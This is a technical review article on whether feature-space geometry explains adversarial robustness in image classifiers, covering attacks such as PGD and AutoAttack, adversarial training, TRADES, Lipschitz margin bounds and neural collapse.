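# Feature-space geometry as an explanation of adversarial robustness

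## Adversarial examples, defences and feature space

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep giving the right answer after someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way have almost none. Szegedy and colleagues described the problem in 2013, and researchers have built hundreds of defended networks since. A popular explanation of why some defences work is geometric. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. On this account, a robust network is one that places images of the same class close together, images of different classes far apart, and an attacked image near its original.

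### From pixels to a label

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including ships, trucks and frogs. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so it enters the network as a list of 3,072 numbers, $x$. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The penultimate layer outputs a shorter list, $f$, called the image's *feature vector*, which has 640 numbers in WideResNet-28-10, a common design in this field. The space of all such vectors is the *feature space*.

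The final layer has a weight vector $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$ for each class $j$. It computes the score $w_j \cdot f + b_j$ from the feature vector $f$, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. The boundary between "ship" and "truck" is the set of points where those two scores are equal, which is flat in feature space. Any curvature in the corresponding boundary in input space comes from the earlier layers.

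Every successful attack must move the feature vector across one of these flat boundaries. This is true by construction and does not by itself explain robustness. The substantive claim is that the arrangement of the clean images' feature vectors determines how hard the boundary is to cross.

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The network computes the class probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates its scores and scales the results to sum to one.

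### Attacks, and how to tell whether they fail

Suppose a network correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $c$. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an *adversarial example* as any valid image $z$ within a distance ε of $x$ that the network assigns to a class other than $c$. The limit ε is the *perturbation budget*. The most common measure of distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

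A gradient-based attack calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then shifts each value in that direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once, using the whole perturbation budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for that budget, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. A weak attack makes a poor defence look good, and this has happened often enough to shape the field.

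Croce and Hein traced some of the failures to PGD itself. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the attack stuck. The cross-entropy loss causes a subtler problem. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it brings the probability of the predicted class so close to one that the gradient is rounded to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. In a published CIFAR-10 defence, they found that the gradient vanished in almost every coordinate with the network's original scores, making PGD ineffective. When they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack gave a lower and far more accurate estimate of robustness.

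Their remedy was *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss. The other divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by a second gap between scores, so that any common factor cancels. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the network up to 5,000 times and ignores gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tried the set on published defences. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that, of 49 deterministic defences, all but one scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 by more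 than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30.

### Adversarial training

One approach survived this kind of scrutiny. *Adversarial training* trains the network on attacked images, which the training procedure generates afresh as the network changes. Formally, it looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

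where $y$ is the correct label, δ the perturbation, $L$ the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation within budget that hurts most. The outer minimum is the defender's: choose weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice a few steps of PGD stand in for it. Madry and colleagues made this the standard recipe in 2018.

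TRADES, a variant that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a penalty for the largest gap an attacker can create between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The weight on the penalty sets how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. The penalty is close to one part of the geometric picture, in which attacked images stay near their originals, but it applies to the output probabilities and does not directly constrain the feature vectors.

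RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack, gives these figures for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (budget marginally smaller) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Leading entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which measured how robustness grows with model size, data quantity and data quality. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the network first in June 2026. It is much larger than earlier networks and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. The first paper's scaling laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%.

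MeanSparse is an operator, added to the leading network after training, that suppresses small deviations of the network's features from their mean. It raises the AutoAttack score to 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore names the result the most robust CIFAR-10 model. But RobustBench also lists a result for a stronger attack, which replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Under that attack the score is 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operator, so the stronger attack eliminated the gain from modifying the features directly.

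According to Bunzel, the best ImageNet entry on the leaderboard, which also uses MeanSparse, has 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy, and no model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) have since reached 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with larger models and more synthetic images, though the two robust accuracies are directly comparable only if the attack budgets match. Bunzel also compared defended CIFAR-10 networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, where such a match was available. At the 8/255 budget, the defended networks were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images.

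### The geometric explanation

In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation of why adversarial training works and why ordinary networks fail so completely. They argued that the main reason adversarial perturbations exist is "the close proximity of different class samples in the learned feature space". All the images an attacker could make from one photograph within the budget map to a small region of feature space around that photograph's feature vector. An attack is easy if the region around a ship overlaps the region around a truck, and hard if the regions stay apart.

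Mustafa and colleagues blamed the loss function for adversarial vulnerability. Cross-entropy trains a network to put each feature vector on the correct side of the boundaries, but it does not explicitly require a margin between classes. Their prototype conformity loss pulls feature vectors towards a centre for their class and pushes the centres apart. In their pictures of two-dimensional feature spaces, attacked images leave their own cluster in an ordinarily trained network but end up in the correct cluster in a network trained with the new loss. The pictures show the effect of only one attack, PGD, so they don't rule out that a stronger attack would succeed.

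Later the same year, *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Smith, 2019) generalised the idea, proposing that compactness within classes and separation between them is a general factor in robustness. Smith drew on several defences that train networks to cluster their feature vectors, and used the proposal to group a range of older results. For example, Smith suggested that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, might make networks vulnerable because it limits how far apart the classes can get. Smith presented this as a hypothesis and left the testing to others.

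Defensive distillation, one of the examples, shows how easily the principle can mislead. It trains a network with its scores divided by a constant $T$ and then drops the division at test time, which makes the scores $T$ times larger. Smith counted this as an increase in the separation between classes, and hence as a reason for the defence's apparent success. But multiplying every score by the same constant changes no decision, so every adversarial example remains adversarial. The scaling can, however, flatten the gradient until PGD stalls, a failure that Croce and Hein documented. Raw distance between classes therefore cannot be what protects an input, and any workable version of the explanation has to compare that distance with something else.

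Smith put adversarial training in the taxonomy's second category, for defences that remove or neutralise "non-robust" properties of images, meaning patterns that help to tell the classes apart in the data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Although Smith named compactness and separation as a general factor, the paper did not use it to explain adversarial training, the most successful defence. Measurements are needed to find out whether adversarial training also compacts and separates the feature vectors.

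### Two meanings of "feature"

Smith used the word "feature" in two ways, as does the wider literature. A *feature vector* is the list of activations for one image in a given layer, which is a point in feature space. An image feature is a property that many images share, such as fur or a wheel. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, often associate such a property with a *feature direction*, a direction $v$ in activation space along which the property grows stronger. The product $v \cdot f$ then measures how strongly the network represents the property in an image with feature vector $f$. Each image has one feature vector per layer, and that vector can have components along many feature directions.

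The two usages lead to different geometric accounts of why attacks succeed, and evidence for one account is not evidence for the other. One concerns distances between the vectors of different images, while the other concerns angles between directions and whether pushing an image along one direction also moves it along another.

### Three questions

People who say that geometry explains robustness may mean different things. Some mean only the descriptive claim that robust networks have a distinctive geometry that ordinary ones lack. This could be true and still be of little use, because the geometry might be a by-product of whatever makes the networks robust.

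If *imposing* the geometry makes a network robust, the geometry is more than a by-product, and a designer could aim for it directly. However, RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network that Mustafa and colleagues trained at 0.28% robust accuracy, which is a reason for caution.

The most demanding version of the claim is that if geometry explains robustness, measuring it in a new network, or around a new image, should predict how well that network or image will resist an attack before anyone has run one. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of testing this. They trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, three in the ordinary way and 45 adversarially, and measured how far an attack moved each image's penultimate-layer representation relative to the typical distance between clean images. The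 adversarially trained networks never showed more movement than the ordinary one in any comparison, which is consistent with the descriptive claim. But the networks that lost the least accuracy against the single-step ℓ∞ attack they had trained on were the ones whose representations moved most at the larger attack budgets.

Much of this apparent evidence against the predictive claim comes from unequal tests. At the same nominal budget, the ordinary network lost 23 points of accuracy to FGSM but under six to the ℓ∞ attack, so the networks that seemed to do best had faced a much weaker attack. When Ismalej and colleagues attacked all the networks with FGSM at the largest budget, the ordinary network lost 86 points, the ℓ∞-trained one 72 and the FGSM-trained one 33. Their representations followed the same order, with the ordinary network's moving most and the FGSM-trained network's least.

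## How separated features could protect an input, and when they do not

An attacker can change an image by at most ε. This change moves the feature vector that the network's earlier layers compute, and the label changes only if the vector crosses one of the final layer's flat boundaries. Separating the classes can leave more room between a feature vector and the nearest boundary. But it does not by itself limit how far the vector moves, and even a small change to the image may move it a long way.

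### Two distances to the same boundary

The *input margin* of an image is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's decision. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write it as

$$d_{\text{in}}(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_p : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x)\}$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the label the network gives to $x$, and $p$ says which norm measures the change. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose input margin exceeds ε.

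Computing the input margin exactly is intractable for deep networks. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the margin can be no larger than the change the attack made. If an attack fails, it may have missed a nearby boundary, so the failure doesn't establish a lower bound.

The *feature margin* is the distance from the feature vector to the nearest boundary in feature space. This one is easy to compute, because the boundaries there are flat. Write $s_j = w_j \cdot f + b_j$ for the score of class $j$, and suppose the network assigns the image to class $i$. Moving the feature vector by η changes the gap $s_i - s_j$ by $(w_i - w_j)\cdot\eta$, and the size of that product is at most $\|w_i - w_j\|_q\,\|\eta\|_p$. The shortest movement that closes the gap therefore has length

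$$m_{ij} = \frac{s_i - s_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the movement. For Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the two are the same. If the ℓ∞ norm measures the movement, the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two weight vectors. The feature margin $m$ is the smallest $m_{ij}$ over all the rival classes. For example, a score gap of 6 to a class whose weight vector is 2 away gives $m_{ij} = 3$, and the margin is also 3 unless another class has a smaller $m_{ij}$.

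When all the weight vectors are equally far from one another, the nearest decision boundary in feature space is the one with the second-highest-scoring class, and the feature margin is the gap between the top two scores divided by a constant. Ngnawé and colleagues use that gap as an easily computed proxy for the input margin, which works only in networks where ranking images by the gap gives much the same order as ranking them by input margin.

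### From the feature margin to the input margin

What connects the two margins is the *Lipschitz constant* of the layers before the last one, written $L$ (it has nothing to do with the loss, which shares the letter). It is the largest ratio of feature movement to input movement between any two inputs. A *local* Lipschitz constant considers only inputs in some region around $x$. The bound is

$$d_{\text{in}}(x) \;\ge\; \frac{m(x)}{L}.$$

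The guarantee holds because a change of size $\|\delta\|$ moves the feature vector by at most $L\|\delta\|$. If $\|\delta\|$ is below $m/L$, the vector moves less than $m$ and cannot reach a boundary. If $L$ is valid only within a distance $r$ of the image, the guarantee also holds only within that distance.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* proves this for any classifier placed on top of any network, and describes the theorem as somewhat trivial. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, had already stated it for a linear final layer. They also gave a variant in which the Lipschitz constant $L$ covers the whole network, including the final layer. For Euclidean distances, the bound is then the gap between the top two scores divided by $\sqrt2\,L$.

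The bound is only a lower limit, and the true input margin can be far larger. Finding $L$ exactly is computationally hard even for a two-layer network. It is easier to bound $L$ by multiplying the constants of the individual layers, but this assumes that every layer stretches its input in the worst possible direction. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much this loosens the margin bound in a network trained without regularisation. Multiplying the layer constants gave a margin bound about one-fortieth of the one implied by the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using the slope near each image instead raised the bound by only another 13%, and the smallest successful perturbation was 1.8 times larger than that. These ratios are rough because a search for steep slopes can miss the steepest, but nearly all of the looseness came from multiplying the layer constants.

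*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), concludes that the bound is of little practical use on its own. Every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant, so having one does not set a network apart. Nobody knows the constant's value after ordinary training, which is not designed to enlarge the bound. The solution is to build the network from layers whose constants are at most 1, so that their product is also at most 1, and then train for large gaps between scores. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales such networks to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, these networks improved the share of images correctly classified and provably protected by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind, at a budget of ε = 1.

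A network with a large Lipschitz constant is not necessarily fragile, because robustness depends on the network's slope near the images. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that a network can have perfect robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large global constant if the steep parts are away from the images.

### How far apart is far enough?

Mustafa and colleagues put the geometric explanation into two propositions. Both concern the set of feature vectors that an attacker can reach from an image $x$,

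$$\mathcal P_\varepsilon(x;\theta) = \{F_\theta(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $F_\theta$ is the part of the network that computes the features and θ its weights. The first is the claim that less overlap between classes makes attacks harder. The second adds a threshold. Let λ be the radius of the reachable set, or more exactly the largest distance from its centre to the edge of a convex region that encloses it. If the two closest samples from different classes are more than 2λ apart in feature space, then Mustafa and colleagues state that the result is a decision boundary with guaranteed robustness within the budget.

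The factor of two comes from the triangle inequality. If each clean feature vector is at the centre of its reachable set, an attacked vector stays within λ of its own clean vector and is more than λ from the clean vector of any image in another class. A rule that picks the class of the nearest clean vector therefore classifies the attacked vector correctly. The network's final layer uses a different rule, and its boundary may lie close to one class and far from the other, in which case the wide gap does not help the class nearer the boundary. A gap measured on the training images also guarantees nothing about a test image that falls inside it.

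The more serious difficulty is that λ depends on the weights θ as well as on the attacker's budget and the data, so training that pushes the classes apart also changes how far an attack can move a feature vector. The Lipschitz bound gives λ ≤ $L$ε, so a separation of more than 2$L$ε would be enough, but separating the classes does not keep $L$ small. Training can double both the distance between classes and λ, leaving the network as easy to attack as before. The loss function that Mustafa and colleagues built on these propositions acts on the distances between feature vectors and class centres, and has no term for λ.

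A condition on the closest pair is also a poor guide to the typical image. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained a linear classifier directly on pixels to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, so they could compute every input margin exactly. As training went on, the smallest margin grew, but the average margin shrank and most images became easier to attack. This continued even after the classifier had stopped making errors on its training images.

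### An example with one number

Suppose the input is a single number $x$, and the correct label is its sign, so the boundary is at 0. The network computes one feature, $\tanh(kx)$, and outputs the sign of that feature. Tanh ranges from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at 0, so the feature has slope $k$ at the boundary. Changing $k$ from one positive value to another doesn't change the label of any input, so the input margin at $x = 0.05$ is 0.05 for every positive $k$.

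For two classes, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a lower bound of $s/C$ on the distance from $x$ to any adversarial example, where $s$ is the size of the output at $x$ and $C$ is the Lipschitz constant.

| | k = 1 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature at x = 0.05 (equal to its feature margin) | 0.05 | 0.9999 |
| Feature at x = 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.0000 |
| Distance between the features of 0.05 and −0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
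| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 100 |
| Lower bound on the input margin | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Actual input margin | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With $k = 100$, the features look like those of a robust network. The two positive inputs, 0.05 and 0.5, have nearly the same feature value, and the negative inputs are at the opposite end of the scale. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within one rises from about a quarter to about 22,000. However, the input margin is unchanged, and the guaranteed part of it has fallen to a fifth of its earlier value.

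To measure protection, the distance between classes has to be divided by how far an attacker can move an input in feature space. Defensive distillation already ruled out raw distance as a measure. This example also rules out distance divided by the spread within each class, which is what "compact and well-separated" features usually means.

Mustafa and colleagues' condition passes the test for this reason. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can push 0.05 across the boundary to −0.01. With $k = 1$, the reach λ is 0.06, and the distance of 0.10 between the features of 0.05 and −0.05 is less than 2λ = 0.12. With $k = 100$, the distance grows to 2.00, but λ grows to 1.76, so the distance is still less than 2λ = 3.52. The condition is correctly not met in either case, since the attack succeeds in both.

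The floor of 0.01 is pessimistic because the slope reaches 100 only at the boundary. Measured only between 0.05 and points within 0.05 of it, the stretch is at most about 20, and dividing 0.9999 by 20 gives the true margin of about 0.05. A bound can thus get worse while the network's decisions stay the same, so a falling certificate does not by itself show that the network is fragile.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* has some evidence that real networks do something like raising $k$. Its training method adds random noise to each image and penalises the network when the feature vector moves too far in response. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the penalty started low, rose over the first five to ten passes through the data and then declined. The paper's interpretation is that the network begins with its features bunched together and spreads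 them out to tell the classes apart, which makes it more sensitive to noise until the penalty starts to reduce that sensitivity.

### Multiplying everything by ten

A simpler example is to multiply every feature by ten and divide the final layer's weights by ten. The scores don't change, so the network makes the same decision on every input, attacked or not. The distances between classes and the feature margin $m$ become ten times larger, but so does the Lipschitz constant $L$, so $m/L$ stays the same.

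*Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a training method in which this problem arises. The method rewards a large feature margin, which a network can increase simply by scaling up its feature space. To prevent this, the method divides the margin by the length of the longest feature vector in the current batch of images. This correction would not work in the tanh example, where no feature exceeds 1 however large $k$ becomes.

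Rescaling can also lower the Lipschitz constant. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant produces a network whose constant is 1, with the same boundaries, accuracy and robustness. So a low Lipschitz constant is as uninformative on its own as a large separation. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same feature vector has a constant of zero, and no attack can change its label, but it is useless as a classifier.

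### Separation in the data

In the space of images, an attacker can change an input by at most ε whatever the network, and separation has a definite meaning. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. That is almost seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031, so an attacker within that budget cannot turn any of these images into a training image from another class.

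Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. It gives each class a score equal to the distance from the input to the nearest point of that class, divided by $r$, and chooses the class with the lowest score. An image's own class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Changing the image by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score. The proof assumes that we know where all the images of a class lie, which we don't, but the measured separations give no sign that the data themselves force networks to be fragile.

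Well-separated data make a robust classifier possible. They do not make ordinary training find one, as its robust accuracy of zero on CIFAR-10 shows.

Does the geometry of the data matter at all, then? Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether robustness rises with the ratio of between-class to within-class distance among the images. They built three datasets with the same image size, the same number of classes (11) and the same number of images per class:

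- In the *style* classes, the label was the photo-editing preset applied to a picture. Each photograph appeared in every class, so images from different classes were often closer together than images from the same class.
- The *content* classes were 11 ordinary ImageNet categories.
- The *band* classes were random noise. Every pixel of an image in the first class had a value from 0 to 23, in the second from 24 to 47, and so on, so that on average the distances within a class were smaller than those between classes.

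Li and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each dataset and attacked it with FGSM at a range of strengths. The network trained on styles was the least robust, followed by the one trained on content and then the one trained on bands, which matches the order of the ratios. When they made the bands overlap, robustness fell.

Li and colleagues argue that showing a cause requires making robustness worse as well as better. Their design does both, while defence papers usually show only the improvement. Still, they tested only three datasets, which differ in much besides the ratio. A classifier can sort the band images by average brightness alone, and an attacker would then have to shift the whole image by about 12 levels to reach the next band. Recognising a photo-editing style is a different sort of problem. The ratio for the content classes was also more an expectation than a controlled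 quantity, and Li and colleagues say that a generator producing images at a chosen ratio would be a more rigorous test. They chose FGSM because it is weak, fearing that stronger attacks would remove the contrast between the networks.

Li and colleagues measured distances between the input images, not between learned features. Even taken at face value, their result suggests only that some classification problems leave more room for a robust boundary than others. It gives no reason to think that a network creates such room by spreading out its feature vectors for a fixed set of images, because the distances between the images stay the same.

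### Separation with limited movement

The explanation depends on both how well the features are separated and how far an attacker can move them. An image is safe at budget ε if the attacker can only move its feature vector by less than its feature margin $m$, which $L\varepsilon < m$ guarantees. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a feature vector can move a long way parallel to a decision boundary without changing the prediction. An attack on class $i$ succeeds only if the movement raises the score of some other class $j$ above that of class $i$, which requires $(w_j - w_i)\cdot\Delta f > s_i - s_j$.

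In an early theoretical paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) compared distances in the network's feature space with distances in the space a human uses to judge the same images. A classifier is always robust only if inputs that are close for the human are also close for the network. They showed that one unnecessary feature can be enough to violate this condition, because an attacker can change that feature while the human still sees the same object.

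Yang and colleagues' measurements fit the combined account. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the change that moved the network's outputs furthest relative to the size of the change, then averaged these ratios to get a kind of local Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, the constant was 426 for a network trained in the ordinary way and 13 for one trained with TRADES, which kept 48.58% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. But a network trained with a penalty on steep gradients and one trained adversarially had similar constants, 28.5 and 26.2, and very different robust accuracies, 21% and 44%. This is unsurprising given the rescaling argument, since the constants mean little until one divides the margins by them.

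*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* tested the two halves together. It trained small networks with a linear final layer, with and without the penalty on movement under noise, then froze the earlier layers and replaced the linear layer with other classifiers. One was a prototype classifier, which stores one example image per class and picks the class whose example is nearest in feature space. This rule's margin has a simple formula. On MNIST, with a PGD budget of 0.20, the network with both the penalty and the prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy, while every network without the penalty fell to nearly zero.

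On CIFAR-10, the same combination was also the best under FGSM and PGD. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, succeeded against the prototype classifier at an average Euclidean distance of 0.194 with or without the penalty. The penalty was meant to limit the movement of feature vectors to 0.032 times the size of the noise. Movement exceeded that limit for 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, so the experiment on the harder dataset barely tested the effect of limited movement.

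## What adversarial training does to the feature space

Ordinary training already makes the features of the training images about as compact and well separated as they can be, if it goes on long enough. This is a problem for the geometric explanation, because the resulting networks have almost no robustness. To see what adversarial training changes, we have to look at where attacked images land in feature space as well as how clean ones cluster.

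### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained networks of three common designs on seven image datasets, and continued training after the networks had stopped making errors on their training images. The loss still falls in this phase because the network can become more confident in its predictions. The penultimate layer settled into much the same arrangement in every case, which they named *neural collapse*.

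Write $\mu_c$ for the mean feature vector of the training images in class $c$, $\mu_G$ for the mean over all classes, and $K$ for the number of classes. As training continues, four things happen:

- *Each class shrinks to a point.* Every feature vector $f$ of class $c$ approaches $\mu_c$, so the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, the average of $(f-\mu_c)(f-\mu_c)^\top$, goes to zero.
- *The means become equally spaced.* The centred means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ approach the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-\frac{1}{K-1}$.
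- *The final layer lines up with the means.* The weight vector $w_c$ comes to point in the same direction as $\mu_c-\mu_G$.
- *The network picks the nearest mean.* Its decision, $\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot f+b_c)$, comes to agree with $\arg\min_c\|f-\mu_c\|$.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle around their common centre, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is called a *simplex*. With ten classes, the cosine between any two means, measured from the centre, is −1/9, which is an angle of about 96 degrees. No arrangement of ten vectors puts every pair further apart.

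The usual measure of the first property is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W)$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudoinverse. It in effect divides the spread within classes by the spread between them, so multiplying all the features by ten leaves it unchanged. But a better ratio doesn't necessarily mean more protection, since in the tanh example the ratio improved enormously while the input margin stayed the same.

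Collapse also determines the feature margin. If the ten centred class means each have length $r$, any two are $1.49r$ apart and the boundary runs halfway between them, so every training image has a feature margin of about $0.75r$. With enough training, the cross-entropy loss therefore produces a margin between classes, at least on the training images, although Mustafa and colleagues faulted it for not requiring one.

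Papyan and colleagues claimed that this makes networks more robust. For each combination of dataset and network design, they attacked 100 test images with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and divided the size of the change by the length of the image vector. This ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 between the first epoch (pass through the data) without training errors and the last epoch. Since the mean is almost ten times the median, a few combinations must have gained far more than most. The comparison is between two stages of the same training run, so anything else that changed between them could account for the gain. A network can also improve by this measure and still be defenceless against attacks of the usual size.

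### Attacked images leap to another cluster

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, studied where attacked images end up in feature space. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet-18, for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Their main attack used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. They measured the four properties separately for clean training images, the same images with random noise, and attacked versions.

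In the normally trained networks, the features of clean images collapsed as expected, and random noise disturbed the pattern only slightly. The attacks reduced accuracy to zero, and the pattern disappeared. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true labels, they found neither tight clusters nor a simplex.

The structure came back when Su and colleagues grouped the same images by the labels the network had given them. For example, the mean feature vector of the attacked images classified as "truck" pointed in nearly the same direction as that of the clean trucks. They call this *cluster leaping* and point out that the attack doesn't obviously require it, since PGD only raises the loss on the true label and could have moved the feature vector far from every class. The result is perhaps less surprising given that cross-entropy loss keeps rising as the network grows more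 confident in a wrong answer, so the attack can still increase the loss after the label has flipped.

These attacks send many more images to some classes than to others, which distorts measurements that assume classes of equal size. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the test with targeted attacks that pushed images from each class towards the next class on the list, and all of the attacks succeeded. The means of the attacked images were again equally spaced in angle and close to the clean means of the target classes. However, the means had unequal lengths, and the attacked images' vectors were more scattered around them than clean images' vectors are around theirs.

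The distance between two class means in a collapsed ten-class network is about $1.49r$, twice the feature margin. This is the best separation available for the clean features, but an attacker with the usual budget can move features across roughly all of it. In Mustafa and colleagues' terms, the reach λ has grown along with the distance between classes.

### One simplex for clean and attacked images

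Su and colleagues also trained the same two designs adversarially, until the networks classified every training image correctly, clean or attacked. Neural collapse occurred here too. The clean images formed one simplex and the attacked images another, and the angle between corresponding means shrank towards zero, so the two simplexes coincided. Images were more spread out around the vertices than in ordinary networks, especially the attacked ones. The two sets of means drifted apart early in training, as clean clusters began to form and attacks began to pull images out of them, and later came back together.

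The collapse of the attacked images is expected, because they are the training set here and the training set is what collapses. The result for the clean images is more informative. Although the network never trains on them directly, they end up at the same vertices, and closer to those vertices than the attacked images do.

The fourth property gives a simple way to test the arrangement, by discarding the final layer and assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. In the adversarially trained networks, this rule comes to agree with the network on the training images. The network classifies all of those correctly, so the rule is also close to 100% accurate on them, attacked or not. In the ordinary networks, the feature vectors of attacked images lie near the wrong mean, so the rule misclassifies them, as the network does.

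On the test set, however, the adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy below 40%, and the attacked images formed no simplex. The networks also showed *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. The regular geometry on the training set therefore occurs at a stage when robust accuracy on test images has already fallen from its peak.

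Su and colleagues also applied the nearest-mean rule to earlier layers, using class means computed from each layer's activations. In the early layers of ordinary networks, attacked images were as clustered as clean ones. The rule classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly in both the training and test sets, while the full network classified none correctly. The perturbation seems to start small and grow as it passes through the layers. The attack targeted the output of the whole network, so this result doesn't show that the early layers resist attack. An attack aimed at the early-layer rule would presumably do much better. The early layers of ordinary networks also scored higher on this test than those of adversarially trained networks, but this means little because each network was tested on different images, built to attack that network.

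### TRADES reaches robustness without collapse

Robustness does not depend on attacked and clean images sharing a tight simplex, because TRADES produces robust networks without one. Su and colleagues trained both designs with TRADES and drove the loss on clean images and the penalty towards zero, so the networks fitted the training data as well as the adversarially trained ones had. But their measures of collapse stayed about ten times larger, on clean and attacked images alike, and their class means never approached a simplex. The results were the same on CIFAR-100, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and with attacks measured in the Euclidean norm.

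Su and colleagues seem right to conclude that neural collapse is not necessary for robust classification. TRADES even scores higher than standard adversarial training on RobustBench, though those scores come from different networks than the ones they measured. Collapse of the clean features is not sufficient either, since the ordinary networks show it without being robust.

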